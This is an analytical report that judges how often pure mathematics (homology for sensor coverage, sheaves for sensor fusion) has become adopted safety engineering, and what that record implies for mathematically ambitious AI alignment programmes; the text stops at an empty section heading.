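# How often abstract mathematics has become usable safety engineering, and what the record predicts for AI alignment

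## What counts as an import and what counts as a usable tool

An *import* is a body of mathematics that people developed mainly for its own sake and later applied to an engineering problem. Some imports bear on engineering in which a mistake can kill people, such as keeping aircraft apart or checking the software of a flight computer. How often does an import give engineers something they can use? The answer matters because several research programmes now hope to make artificial intelligence safe through new mathematics, and at least one of their funders cites past successes in support.

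Mathematicians tend to be optimistic that abstract mathematics will prove useful. Robert Ghrist of the University of Pennsylvania applies topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching, to robotics and sensor networks. He told Hartnett (2015) that abstract discoveries commonly lead to important applications, though it can take a long time. Matrices once seemed esoteric, and computer graphics now depends on them. But such examples are a biased sample, because people remember the mathematics that got used.

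One of Ghrist's projects shows what an import involves. In 1998 the engineer Daniel Koditschek wanted to program robots on a warehouse floor so that they would never collide. In topological terms, the positions of all the robots together are a single point in a space of many dimensions, and every point at which two robots would touch is forbidden. Avoiding collisions then means steering one point around the forbidden regions. Koditschek and Ghrist published a solution in 2002. Whether this import also became a tool depends on things like whether any warehouse ever used the solution.

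### Hazards, assumptions and guarantees

Safety engineers start from what they want to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a *loss* as the loss of anything the people concerned value, such as a life, a vehicle or a mission. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its environment. Hazards are things engineers can influence. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind or move the nearest city, but they can influence whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the environment. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

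Mathematics can be applied to a constraint once someone writes it down exactly. A *specification* is the exact statement of what a system must or must not do, and *formal verification* means proving, usually with software, that a model of the system meets it. The guarantee is always conditional. The proof shows that the specification holds if certain assumptions about the system and its environment hold, but it does not show that those assumptions are true.

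Some guarantees come with a *certificate*, a mathematical object that establishes a property of the system and that a machine can check. For example, finding out by hand that 8,051 is not prime takes a while, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The standard example in engineering is the Lyapunov function, a sort of generalised energy. If an engineer can find a quantity that is zero at the system's intended resting state, positive everywhere nearby, and falling along every motion the system can make, then small disturbances die away, and nobody has to simulate them one by one. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme on mathematical assurance, stresses that certificates are attractive because checking one takes far less work than finding it. An untrusted person or program can do the searching, so long as the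 checker is sound.

*Certification*, a separate concept despite the similar word, is the process by which a regulator decides that a product is safe enough to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the binding rule for large aircraft in the United States in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The guidance issued with it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to meet the rule and sorts failures by severity. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it. The ceilings for the next two classes down, "hazardous" and "major", are about one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand per flight hour.

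The famous one in a billion has humble origins. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally:

$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

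The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, but it warns against using the number alone. A calculated probability below that is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Certification practice offers two lessons for imports. The first is that a guarantee nobody needs has no value as safety engineering, however hard it was to prove. The FAA sets no probability requirement for failures that have no effect on safety. Suppose someone had a *machine-checked proof*, a proof whose every step a small trusted program has verified, that seat-back screens never freeze. The regulator would still want to know only that the screens cannot start a fire, give someone a shock or disturb safety-critical equipment. The second lesson is that a guarantee can also be unnecessary because engineers already get what they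 need from an *incumbent method*, the technique they use for the same problem today. An import has to improve on that technique in cost, coverage or confidence.

The other lesson is that the "if" needs to be justified. The FAA says that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques, and asks applicants to justify all three. Leveson and Thomas describe cases in which nobody had managed to do this. A manufacturer calculated that the cells of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. On the Mars Polar Lander, sensors in the legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not include them.

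Leveson and Thomas also describe a thrust-reverser accident that matches the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. Reversers slow an aircraft after landing and are dangerous in the air, so the designers locked them until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under load. The A320 landed fast, with a tailwind, on a wet runway. Its left gear touched down nine seconds after its right, more than halfway along the runway, and the reversers stayed locked until then. The aircraft ran off the end into an embankment and two people died. A mathematician could have proved beforehand that the reversers never deploy unless both gears carry load. The theorem would have been true, but it would not have helped, because "both gears carry load" was a poor stand-in for "the aircraft is on the ground". Leveson and Thomas use these examples to recommend their own method over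 older ones, but the examples don't depend on that recommendation.

Applicants can still use new mathematics, because the FAA's guidance is voluntary and the agency will consider other ways of showing compliance. But they have to persuade the agency. Ammann argues that the value of a proof depends on which parties are willing to act on it.

### The adoption scale

Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA, conceived a seven-level scale for the maturity of technologies in 1974, and the agency moved to nine levels in the 1990s. The current version, NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, requires evidence for each level, from a peer-reviewed publication at level 1 to documented results from an actual mission at level 9. Requiring evidence is worth copying, but the levels themselves suit mathematics less well, since they track how closely the test conditions resemble real operation. A team could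 take its own instrument to level 9 on its own mission even if nobody else ever wanted it.

The most telling step for an import is when someone unconnected to its inventor starts using it. Ghrist's account of how mathematics matures comes closer to capturing this. He told Hartnett that a concept moves from pure to applicable, where one can see what the application would be, then to applied, and finally to adopted, where "people outside of mathematics are really using it". The *adoption scale* below makes those stages specific enough to test. Its example, about port cranes whose cables might tangle, is invented.

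| Level | What has happened | Invented example | Evidence that places a case there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theorem | A mathematician proves that a formula about braids picks out every possible tangle of moving cables. | A published proof |
| 2 | Simulation or toy example | Her student tries the formula on ten simulated cranes. | A paper with a simulation or made-up data |
| 3 | Trial by its authors on real data or hardware | The two of them run it on a month of crane records from a real port. | Field data or a hardware test that the authors report |
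| 4 | Use by outsiders for their own work | A port they have never visited plans its shifts with the software. | Users' own papers, code, product manuals or statements |
| 5 | Reliance in a safety decision | An inspector lets two cranes work side by side because the check came out clean. | Certification records, safety cases, operating rules |

A *usable tool* is an import that has reached level 4 or 5. One that has stopped at level 2 or 3 is a *proof of concept*. The *lag* is the number of years between the mathematical result and its first use at level 4 or 5.

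The line falls between levels 3 and 4 because a trial by a method's authors doesn't show whether outsiders would find it useful. The authors understand the theory, choose the test, can repair the method when it breaks, and have a stake in the outcome. Outsiders have to learn the method and give up the advantages of the one they already use, so they will seldom adopt it unless they expect to benefit. A citation is therefore not evidence of level 4, nor is another mathematician's theorem that builds on the first. A joint project in which the company supplies the data and the authors supply the analysis stays at level 3. If the evidence is mixed, the case gets the highest level that at least one document supports.

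Ghrist's dealings with the US Air Force show how wide the gap can be. In March 2015 he presented work on target tracking to its research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, and its scientists then asked how the system would work outside the laboratory. Ghrist compared the conversation to a business negotiation in which one side has specific needs and the other has tools that depend on specific hypotheses. The funding talks broke down a month after his visit. By his account, the laboratory wanted proof of immediate advantage, while he was offering breakthrough research. Both positions make sense. A buyer whose current method works has little reason to pay for a theory's potential, but without a buyer the theory may never get the trial that would show an advantage.

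Wherever its thresholds are set, the scale measures uptake, which is only a rough guide to merit. Outsiders sometimes adopt a fashionable method that doesn't help them, and a good method can stay at level 3 because it lacks decent software or someone to promote it patiently. The scale also puts recent imports at a disadvantage. An import that reached engineers in 2007 has had less than twenty years to find users. The mathematics can be much older than the import; sheaf theory, which is behind Ghrist's Dayton talk, dates from the 1940s. A low level therefore describes a case's uptake as of 2026 and does not rule out later uptake.

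### Alignment and the agendas that bet on mathematics

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight, and cautions that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. A *mathematically ambitious agenda* is an alignment programme whose main planned output is instead new theory or proof. AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers both kinds of research, listed roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute's first funding round drew more than 800 applications and gave about £27 million to some 60 projects, in fields that include mathematics,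 learning theory and economics.

Funders can see an experiment on a current model succeed or fail within months, but they have little to score in a theory about systems that do not yet exist. The institute judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, which mostly amounts to forecasting. Precedents give funders some further evidence. Ammann, whose programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), likens its highest ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind the database language SQL. She also cites a US military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by hired testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Both precedents are successes, so funders cannot learn from them how many comparable projects failed. Nor can they learn whether a new theory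 would arrive in time, which matters as much as the odds of success when horizons are short. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA was redirecting the programme because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar round in 2026 as unlikely.

### How the cases were chosen

Seven bodies of mathematics make up the historical record. Three are topological or geometric and reached engineers in the 2000s: homology, which detects holes in a space; sheaves, which track whether local pieces of information fit together; and non-positively curved complexes, which are spaces built from simple blocks such as cubes and subject to a curvature condition. They are good tests because the mathematics is very pure and its advocates had definite engineering problems in mind. The fourth, topos theory,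 supplies a general setting for logic. This report covers it alongside a rival method for the same aviation problem, proving that aircraft stay apart, because approaches are easier to judge when they address the same task.

The remaining three are lattice theory, which studies ordered structures; real algebraic geometry, which studies the solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities; and type theory, a logic in which a proof can double as a program. They are in the record because engineers demonstrably use them, and doubtful cases alone could not show what success requires. Category theory, the general study of mathematical structures and the maps between them, is also treated separately, because it includes topos theory and ARIA's programme relies on it for its modelling language.

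The seven cases were selected by hand. Three were included because they succeeded, so the share of successes among the seven does not estimate the share among imports in general. Comparing the cases can still show what the used ones had that the others lacked, and how long they took.

Published evidence can also understate use, because a company that adopts a method may never say so publicly and military users often cannot. When a search finds no outside user, this report records "no use found" and lists the places searched, such as later papers, software documentation or regulators' records. This is a weaker claim than "nobody uses it". It is stronger evidence of non-use in civil aviation, which keeps extensive records, than in warehouse operation, where companies have no reason to document their methods publicly.

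## Homology for checking sensor coverage

Suppose a team scatters a few hundred cheap sensors over a region to watch for intruders or a chemical leak. Each sensor monitors a disc around itself, and the team wants to know whether the discs leave a gap. This is easy to check if the team knows the sensors' coordinates. But the sensors may have no positioning equipment, or an adversary may be jamming the satellite signals. Then each sensor can report only which other sensors it receives signals from.

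Engineers already had two approaches to coverage. Geometric methods give exact answers but need exact coordinates. Probabilistic methods don't need coordinates but assume that the sensors lie uniformly at random in a region of known shape. *Coverage and Hole-Detection in Sensor Networks via Homology* (Ghrist and Muhammad, 2005) used homology to seek a guarantee that needs neither the coordinates nor that assumption. Ghrist and Muhammad acknowledged that their tools were old, writing that apart from the simulations, "this paper could have been written in the 1930s".

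### From a radio network to a count of holes

A *simplex* is the simplest solid shape in its dimension: a point, an edge, a filled triangle, a solid tetrahedron and so on. A *simplicial complex* is a collection of simplices that includes every face of each member, so a triangle comes with its three edges. In a sensor network, each sensor is a point, and there are two natural rules for adding edges, triangles and higher-dimensional simplices.

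- The *Čech complex* has a simplex for every group of sensors whose discs share a common point. A classical theorem guarantees that it has the same holes as the region the discs cover. Unfortunately, building it takes precise distances between sensors.
- The *Rips complex* has a simplex for every group of sensors that lie pairwise within a fixed distance, such as radio range. Whenever three sensors all hear one another, the triangle goes in. This takes only the lists of who hears whom, but the resulting holes may differ from the real ones.

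*Homology* counts holes by linear algebra. A *chain* is a weighted sum of simplices of one dimension, and the boundary map $\partial$ sends each simplex to its faces with alternating signs. For a triangle,

$$\partial[a,b,c] = [b,c]-[a,c]+[a,b].$$

A *cycle* is a chain whose boundary is zero, such as a closed loop of edges. Some loops go round a hole, while others are just the rim of a patch of filled triangles. Homology treats the rims as zero:

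$$H_k = \frac{\text{cycles of dimension } k}{\text{boundaries of chains of dimension } k+1}.$$

The dimension of $H_0$ is the number of separate pieces, the dimension of $H_1$ is the number of independent holes that loops can surround, and the dimension of $H_2$ is the number of enclosed cavities.

Checking coverage requires a refinement of homology called *relative homology*, written $H_k(R,F)$, which ignores whatever happens inside a chosen part $F$ of the complex $R$. A chain therefore counts as a cycle if its boundary lies in $F$. Here $F$ is the fence, a ring of sensors along the edge of the region. The aim is to find a sheet of triangles that stretches across the region and ends on the fence.

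### The test with one radius

*Coordinate-Free Coverage in Sensor Networks with Controlled Boundaries via Homology* (de Silva and Ghrist, 2006) gives the simpler version of the test. Sensors can detect each other within a broadcast radius $r_b$, and each covers a disc of radius $r_c \ge r_b/\sqrt{3}$. The region is a polygon with a fence sensor at every vertex. Each fence sensor can identify its two neighbours along the boundary, both of which are within $r_b$. The paper proves that the discs cover the whole region if $H_2(R,F)$ contains a class $[\alpha]$ with $\partial\alpha \neq 0$.

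The proof has two steps. First, any three sensors within broadcast range $r_b$ of one another cover the triangle between them. The worst case is an equilateral triangle of side $r_b$, whose centre is $r_b/\sqrt{3}$ from each corner, hence the condition on $r_c$. Second, the sheet $\alpha$, laid flat on the plane, covers every point of the region. If it missed a point $p$, its boundary would wind around $p$ and yet bound a surface that avoids $p$, which is impossible in a plane. So every point of the region lies in some triangle, and therefore in some disc.

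Take a square of side $r_b$ with a fence sensor at each corner and discs of radius $r_b/\sqrt{2}$. The discs cover the square, because its centre is $r_b/\sqrt{2}$ from every corner. But the diagonals are $r_b\sqrt{2}$ long, so sensors at opposite corners are too far apart to communicate. The Rips complex is therefore a quadrilateral with no triangles to fill it, and the test fails even though the square is covered.

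Now put a fifth sensor at the centre. It hears all four corners, which creates four triangles. With the centre as 0 and the corners as 1 to 4 in order, let

$$\alpha = [0,1,2]+[0,2,3]+[0,3,4]+[0,4,1].$$

In $\partial\alpha$ every edge that touches the centre appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving

$$\partial\alpha = [1,2]+[2,3]+[3,4]+[4,1],$$

which is the fence. The test passes. The sheet $\alpha$ is a certificate in the sense introduced earlier: finding it in a large network takes some linear algebra, but anyone can check it by adding up the edges.

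The refusal in the four-sensor case was reasonable. The sensors would have reported exactly the same connections if their discs had only the minimum radius, $r_b/\sqrt{3}$, and then the centre of the square would have been bare. The test has to be safe for every radius the assumptions allow. If the team knows that its discs are larger, it can recover some of the lost cases. De Silva and Ghrist show that sensors around a loop of $N$ edges cover its interior if their discs have radius at least

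$$\frac{r_b}{2\sin(\pi/N)}.$$

For $N=4$ this is $r_b/\sqrt{2}$, precisely the radius in the example.

Passing the test therefore proves coverage, but a covered network can still fail it, and de Silva and Ghrist warn that one that is "just barely" covered probably will. The earlier test by Ghrist and Muhammad can prove that a hole exists but cannot rule one out. Both tests may be inconclusive for the same network.

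A successful test also shows that the sensors outside the sheet are redundant. In one simulation with 212 sensors, the sheet needed only 101, so the other 111 could sleep to save their batteries.

### The 2007 theorem and its two radii

The weak point of the single-radius test is the fence. Someone who scatters sensors from the air can hardly place one at every vertex of the boundary. De Silva and Ghrist (2007), in *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology*, drop that requirement and allow regions of any dimension $d$. They make six assumptions:

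- **A1.** Each sensor covers a ball of radius $r_c$.
- **A2.** Each sensor broadcasts an identity number. Others receive it as a strong signal within distance $r_s$ and as a weak signal within a larger distance $r_w$.
- **A3.** The radii satisfy $r_c \ge r_s/\sqrt{2}$ and $r_w \ge r_s\sqrt{10}$.
- **A4.** The sensors lie in a bounded region and can tell whether they are within a distance $r_f$ of its boundary, but not where the boundary is or in which direction.
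- **A5.** The region stays in one piece after removal of a strip of width $r_f + r_s/\sqrt{2}$ along its boundary. This rules out narrow necks.
- **A6.** The surface at distance $r_f$ from the boundary does not fold back close to itself. Technically, its injectivity radius is at least $r_s/\sqrt{2}$ on the inner side and $r_s$ on the outer side.

The strong signals produce a Rips complex $R_s$ with a fence $F_s$ made up of the sensors near the boundary. The weak signals produce a larger complex $R_w$ with fence $F_w$. Since $R_s$ sits inside $R_w$, every relative cycle in the first is also one in the second, which gives a map

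$$\iota_*: H_d(R_s,F_s)\to H_d(R_w,F_w).$$

If this map is nonzero, the sensors cover the whole region except possibly the strip along the boundary.

The second radius is there to remove phantoms. For example, if six sensors are equally spaced around a circle with a diameter slightly greater than $r_s$, each is within range of all the others except the one directly opposite. Their Rips complex is the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a cavity even though the sensors all lie in a plane. Phantoms near the boundary can be dangerous. Four fence sensors might sit at the corners of a thin rectangle whose long sides are just shorter than $r_s$ and whose diagonals are longer. If one interior sensor is within range of all four, the triangles it forms with them make a tent whose rim lies in the fence. Relative homology counts the tent as a sheet, even though it covers only a small patch at the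 edge of the region.

At the longer radius, the diagonals appear and fill in the rectangle within the fence, so the tent becomes zero in $H_2(R_w,F_w)$. A sheet that really spans the region can remain nonzero. The weak signals may create new false classes, but these don't affect the test, which considers only classes that already existed at the strong radius. This idea of keeping the features that persist as a scale grows is called *persistent homology*.

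The guarantee has demanding radio requirements. In the plane, de Silva and Ghrist can relax the constants to $r_c \ge r_s/\sqrt{3}$ and $r_w \ge r_s\sqrt{13/3}$, but the weak signal must still carry about 2.1 times as far as the strong one. The test is also centralised, because one computer must receive every sensor's list of neighbours.

### Distributed versions and error rates

Several groups then tried to have the sensors do the computation themselves. In *Distributed Coverage Verification in Sensor Networks Without Location Information* (Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2010), neighbouring sensors repeatedly exchange and average numbers attached to the edges of the complex. The numbers settle into a pattern that reveals the holes, and a further optimisation tightens the pattern into loops around them. After 4,000 rounds on a simulated network of 81 sensors with two holes, the values on the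 12 edges next to the holes were about a thousand times larger than the rest. In another simulation, the method found that 32 of 62 sensors could be switched off.

Dłotko, Ghrist and colleagues (2012) object in *Distributed computation of coverage in sensor networks by homological methods* that thousands of rounds of messages drain batteries and that rounding errors accumulate. They propose deleting simplices in matched pairs that leave the homology unchanged. Sensors can make many of these deletions in parallel and in exact arithmetic. In the simulations, so little of the complex remained that no further homology computation was necessary, though the team could only conjecture that this always happens in the plane. The algorithm still needs a network-wide broadcast to establish that every sensor has finished.

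In *Homology-based Distributed Coverage Hole Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Yan, Vergne and colleagues (2013) studied how much the Rips complex misses when the radius condition fails, using randomly placed sensors and varying the ratio of radio range to sensing range. Up to a ratio of $\sqrt{3}$, which is the condition in the theorem, the complex misses nothing. Above it, three sensors can all communicate with one another and still leave a gap between them that no method using only connections can find. At a ratio of 2, such gaps take up at most about 0.06% of the area, which Yan and colleagues consider negligible. At a ratio of 3, the bound is about 11%, and they suggest adding sensors.

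Their own algorithm looks for the remaining, larger holes. It found 7,354 of 7,363 in a thousand simulated sparse networks, and missed only one hole in each of two denser sets. These are good results for a monitoring system that can tolerate small errors, but accepting those errors means giving up the absolute guarantee that set homology apart from the probabilistic methods.

### Moving sensors and evading intruders

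If the sensors drift, their coverage may have a gap at every moment, yet an intruder may still be unable to stay hidden because each gap closes before the intruder can reach another. De Silva and Ghrist treated time as an extra dimension and stacked the Rips complexes from successive moments. If the stack contains a sheet that separates the beginning from the end, the sensors will detect every intruder. This test is also one-sided. It can fail even when no intruder could stay hidden, because a tunnel through the stack may double back in time, where an intruder cannot follow it.

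Adams and Carlsson (2013), in *Evasion Paths in Mobile Sensor Networks*, looked for an exact test of whether an intruder can evade moving sensors and proved that connectivity data cannot provide one. For stationary sensors, the Čech complex determines whether there is a gap in coverage. For moving sensors, even the Čech complex at every moment is not enough, because two networks can have the same connections throughout and yet an intruder can escape from only one of them. The networks differ in how the covered region sits inside space and time, which the connectivity data does not include.

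The proof is useful to a designer because it shows that the problem might be solved with better sensors but not with a better algorithm. Adams and Carlsson give an exact test for sensors in the plane that can also measure the order of the neighbours around them and obtain some weak information about distance. The later paper *The space of sections of a smooth function* (2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that uses extra algebraic information about the edge of the covered region. *Efficient Evader Detection in Mobile Sensor Networks* (2021) reduces the problem for sensors of the Adams–Carlsson type to a graph that makes the answer easy to read off. *Time-Varying Spaces and Mobile Sensor Networks* (2023) leaves open whether the neighbour order and the Čech complex would be enough together, in which case the sensors would not need to make some harder measurements.

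### Military interest

The US military paid for much of this research. Ghrist's undated project page, *SToMP* (Sensor Topology & Minimal Planning), describes a four-year, $7.98 million grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Ghrist led the project with 15 collaborators, including de Silva, Jadbabaie and Koditschek, the engineer behind the warehouse-robot problem. The project also covered robot coordination and pursuit problems, so only part of the money went to coverage. The papers on both distributed algorithms above acknowledge its support.

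A decade after the first papers, *Greedy Sparse Approaches for Homological Coverage in Location-Unaware Sensor Networks* (Moore, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, still cited the jamming and faking of satellite positioning as a reason to pursue the approach. It compares three ways of switching off redundant sensors without opening a gap. The first checks directly whether removing a sensor would change the homology nearby. The second, called strong collapsing, removes a sensor if one of its neighbours belongs to every maximal group of mutually connected sensors that the sensor itself belongs to. The third counts simplices, which takes less computation but relies on an unproved conjecture.

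Moore tested the three methods on a thousand simulated networks at each of five sizes, with 18 to 30 interior sensors plus eight on the fence. Strong collapsing finished in far fewer rounds than the other two but left more sensors switched on. With 18 interior sensors, it left the smallest possible number on in 23.5% of cases, against 49.1% for the other two. With 30, the figures fell to 8% and 17%. Moore recommends all three only as preparatory steps for other methods.

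### Where the case stands, and why

On the documented evidence, homological coverage is at level 2 of the adoption scale, a proof of concept. The original authors, the distributed-algorithm groups, Yan and colleagues and Moore all tested their methods in simulation. Although Moore did not work on the 2006 and 2007 papers, the Army report does not qualify as level 4 because it extends the method rather than relying on it to run a sensor network. This rating is based on the research literature, not on a search of product manuals, patents or military records up to 2026, so hardware trials or fielded use may exist. One documented hardware trial by the original authors would be enough for level 3.

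The method may have stayed in simulation for at least twelve years because positioning became cheap enough to remove the problem. De Silva and Ghrist call coverage trivial when the locations are known, and Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie cite the cost of positioning equipment as a reason to do without it, so their method becomes less valuable as that cost falls. But this can't be the full explanation, because jamming defeats cheap receivers as well as expensive ones, and the Army's work for settings with jamming was still at the simulation stage in 2017. Lack of money is a poor explanation, given the DARPA grant.

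The theory allows for some departures from its idealised discs. Real radio and sensing ranges are not circular, and de Silva and Ghrist call the assumption "physically unrealistic". But their theorem remains true if some sensors within range fail to connect, because a missing link can only make the test harder to pass. Dłotko and colleagues drop the discs altogether and assume only that any group of sensors in mutual contact covers the area between them.

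The test can certify coverage that doesn't exist if sensors communicate beyond their assumed range. In the earlier example of a square with a sensor at each corner, discs of the minimum radius, $r_b/\sqrt{3}$, leave the centre uncovered. If an unusual signal reflection links two opposite corners, two triangles fill the square and the test certifies coverage despite the gap. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about range has failed, much as the assumption that "both gears carry load" failed at Warsaw. Dłotko and colleagues list false echoes among the things they do not model. Anyone relying on the certificate would have to show that over-long links cannot occur, which requires measuring radios in the field.

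The third explanation is that adding sensors is simpler. The test tends to fail on networks with little overlap, so a team that wants a certificate usually has to deploy more sensors than coverage requires. The extra sensors themselves make a gap less likely, and many users will be content with that. Homology is then most useful for deciding which surplus sensors can sleep. Much of the later research took up this problem, but it turns a safety guarantee into a way to save batteries, and homology has to compete with the many existing methods for sleep scheduling.

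None of these papers describes an engineer who considered and rejected the test, so the explanations are inferences. The explanation about extra sensors seems the strongest, because it follows from the theorem and would apply even where positioning is impossible and the radios work perfectly.

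## Sheaves for combining sensor readings

The homological coverage test uses only the lists of which sensors receive signals from each other. Once the sensors report measurements, engineers also need to know whether the reports agree. A GPS unit gives coordinates, a radio receiver gives a direction and a rough distance, and a person may write down a street corner. Engineers call combining such reports *sensor fusion*, and their existing methods are mostly statistical.

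Jean Leray laid the foundations of sheaf theory as a prisoner of war in Austria, and it grew into a highly technical branch of pure mathematics. In *Sheaf theory*, Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues (2025) trace the explicit use of sheaves on data to the 2010s and credit it mainly to Justin Curry, Robert Ghrist and Michael Robinson.

### The parts of a sheaf

Take a simplicial complex in which each point is a sensor, and a group of sensors forms a simplex when all of them measure the same quantity, such as one person's position. A *sheaf* on this complex adds two things:

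- Every simplex has a *stalk*, the set of values its data can take. The stalk of a GPS unit contains triples of numbers, and the stalk of a written report contains strings of text.
- Every simplex has a *restriction map* to each larger simplex that contains it. The map translates a sensor's data into a form that the whole group can compare. Translating in two steps must give the same result as translating in one.

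A *global section* is a fully consistent set of data, with one value chosen from every stalk so that the restriction maps carry the values to one another. The holes in this report's previous section come from the simplest sheaf, in which every stalk is the number line and every map leaves numbers unchanged.

Real readings almost never match exactly, so a user needs a measure of how badly they disagree. Joslyn, Praggastis and colleagues (2019), in *A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information*, start with the spread within each group of sensors. If the translated readings of a group $\lambda$ are $z_1,\dots,z_k$, with mean $\mu$, the spread is

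$$\hat\sigma_\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

For two readings this is half the distance between them. The *consistency radius* is the largest spread in any group:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_\lambda \hat\sigma_\lambda.$$

The *consistency radius* $\epsilon^*$ is the smallest tolerance at which all the readings agree. Raising the tolerance from zero to $\epsilon^*$ and recording when each group of readings starts to agree gives the *consistency filtration*, which shows where the readings disagree.

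### Robinson's argument for sheaves

Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, argues that sheaves are the natural framework for sensor integration. He starts from six axioms that any integrated sensor system should satisfy. For example, the things observed must form a set, and their attributes must belong to spaces with some notion of distance. Sheaves are exactly the objects that satisfy all six axioms, so existing fusion methods already use parts of sheaf theory, whether or not their designers know it.

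Robinson's workflow has four stages. Engineers first build the sheaf from models of the sensors, before looking at any data. They then compute the consistency radius of the actual readings. Next, they search for a nearby set of readings that is fully consistent. The radius gives a lower bound on how much they must change the data. Finally, they can use *cohomology*, a close relative of homology, to look for blind spots in the system itself.

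The main example combines a flight plan, radar tracks, bearings from two amateur radio operators and a satellite image to search for a crashed airliner. Robinson simulated the data, so the example belongs at level 2 of the adoption scale.

The axioms are general partly because they require so little. If an attribute has no natural distance, for example, Robinson lets the user treat any two different values as one unit apart. This makes it easy to describe a system as a sheaf, but only a trial can give an engineer reason to expect better results.

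### Tracking black bears

Joslyn, Robinson and colleagues ran such a trial in Asheville, North Carolina, where wildlife scientists were already fitting black bears with GPS collars. A researcher made 12 two-hour drives around the city, stopping to locate a collar by radio. The collars were hidden in trees for six of the drives and worn by three female bears for the other six.

Four sensors supplied the data. The car's GPS and a written description of the nearest address or junction gave the researcher's position. The bear's collar gave the bear's position. The fourth sensor, a handheld radio receiver with its own GPS, helped locate both by recording the researcher's position and the compass bearing and approximate distance to the collar. The complex therefore has a triangle joining the three sensors that locate the researcher, and an edge joining the two that locate the bear, the receiver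 and the collar.

The restriction maps do the unit conversions. One turns latitude and longitude into metres on a grid, and another sends the written address to Google Maps. The map from the receiver to the bear's position takes the researcher's coordinates $(x,y)$, the distance $r$ and the angle $\theta$, and computes

$$(x + r\cos\theta,\; y + r\sin\theta).$$

Joslyn and colleagues work through one moment in detail, minute 5.41 of a session with bear N024 in January 2016. As the tolerance rises, the sensors come into agreement in this order:

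| Tolerance (m) | Sensors that now agree | On whose position |
|---|---|---|
| 9.48 | Car GPS and receiver | Researcher |
| 15.9 | Written address and receiver | Researcher |
| 18.42 | All three together | Researcher |
| 20.35 | Car GPS and written address | Researcher |
| 464.5 | Receiver and collar | Bear |

The sensors agree about the researcher's position to within about 20 metres. The jump to 464.5 metres shows that nearly all the disagreement is between the receiver and the collar, which put the bear in places 929 metres apart. Joslyn and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency radius cannot identify which sensor is more trustworthy. An analyst would suspect the receiver, because the researcher could only estimate distance in coarse steps such as 1,000 or 1,500 metres. The radius also fell during the session as the researcher got closer to the bear and the radio fixes improved,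 which supports this suspicion.

However, part of the jump seems to come from a mistake in the sheaf. The spread of 464.5 metres matches a receiver reading with a bearing of 40° and a distance of 1,500 metres. Compass bearings run clockwise from north, so this reading puts the bear 964 metres east and 1,149 metres north of the researcher. The formula above swaps these two numbers because it treats the bearing as an angle measured anticlockwise from east. The swapped numbers give a spread of exactly 464.5 metres, while the correct ones would give about 391.

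The conclusion still holds, because 391 metres is far larger than 20. But the example shows that a large consistency radius can come from either a bad sensor or a bad restriction map. The radius doesn't distinguish between the two, so somebody has to check the maps separately.

### Comparison with a Kalman filter

The team also analysed the data with a *Kalman filter*, a standard tracking method. The filter predicts where the bear and the researcher will be, then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving less weight to noisier sensors. Unlike the consistency radius, it estimates positions, with a margin of error for each. It also estimates each sensor's typical error, which for bear N024 was 664 metres for the radio fix and 16 metres for the collar. This identified the receiver as the weak sensor, which the sheaf could not do.

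These estimates depend on assumptions about how people and bears move and how errors behave. The same run estimated an error of 3 centimetres for the receiver's own GPS and 91 metres for the car's, which is implausible for ordinary equipment. The consistency radius doesn't need these assumptions, and the filtration makes it easy to see which sensors disagree at a given moment. Joslyn and colleagues therefore regard the two methods as complementary.

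They also claim that the sheaf carries more information, because their filter works only after someone has converted the addresses and bearings into common coordinates. This advantage looks small. The sheaf needs the same conversions and simply stores them in its restriction maps. After conversion, the table that tells the filter which sensor measures what is identical, up to signs, to the one behind the sheaf. The filter also follows the bear through time, whereas this sheaf treats each moment separately. (Sheaves can represent whole behaviours over time, and one approach to keeping aircraft apart depends on this.)

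### What a universal language adds

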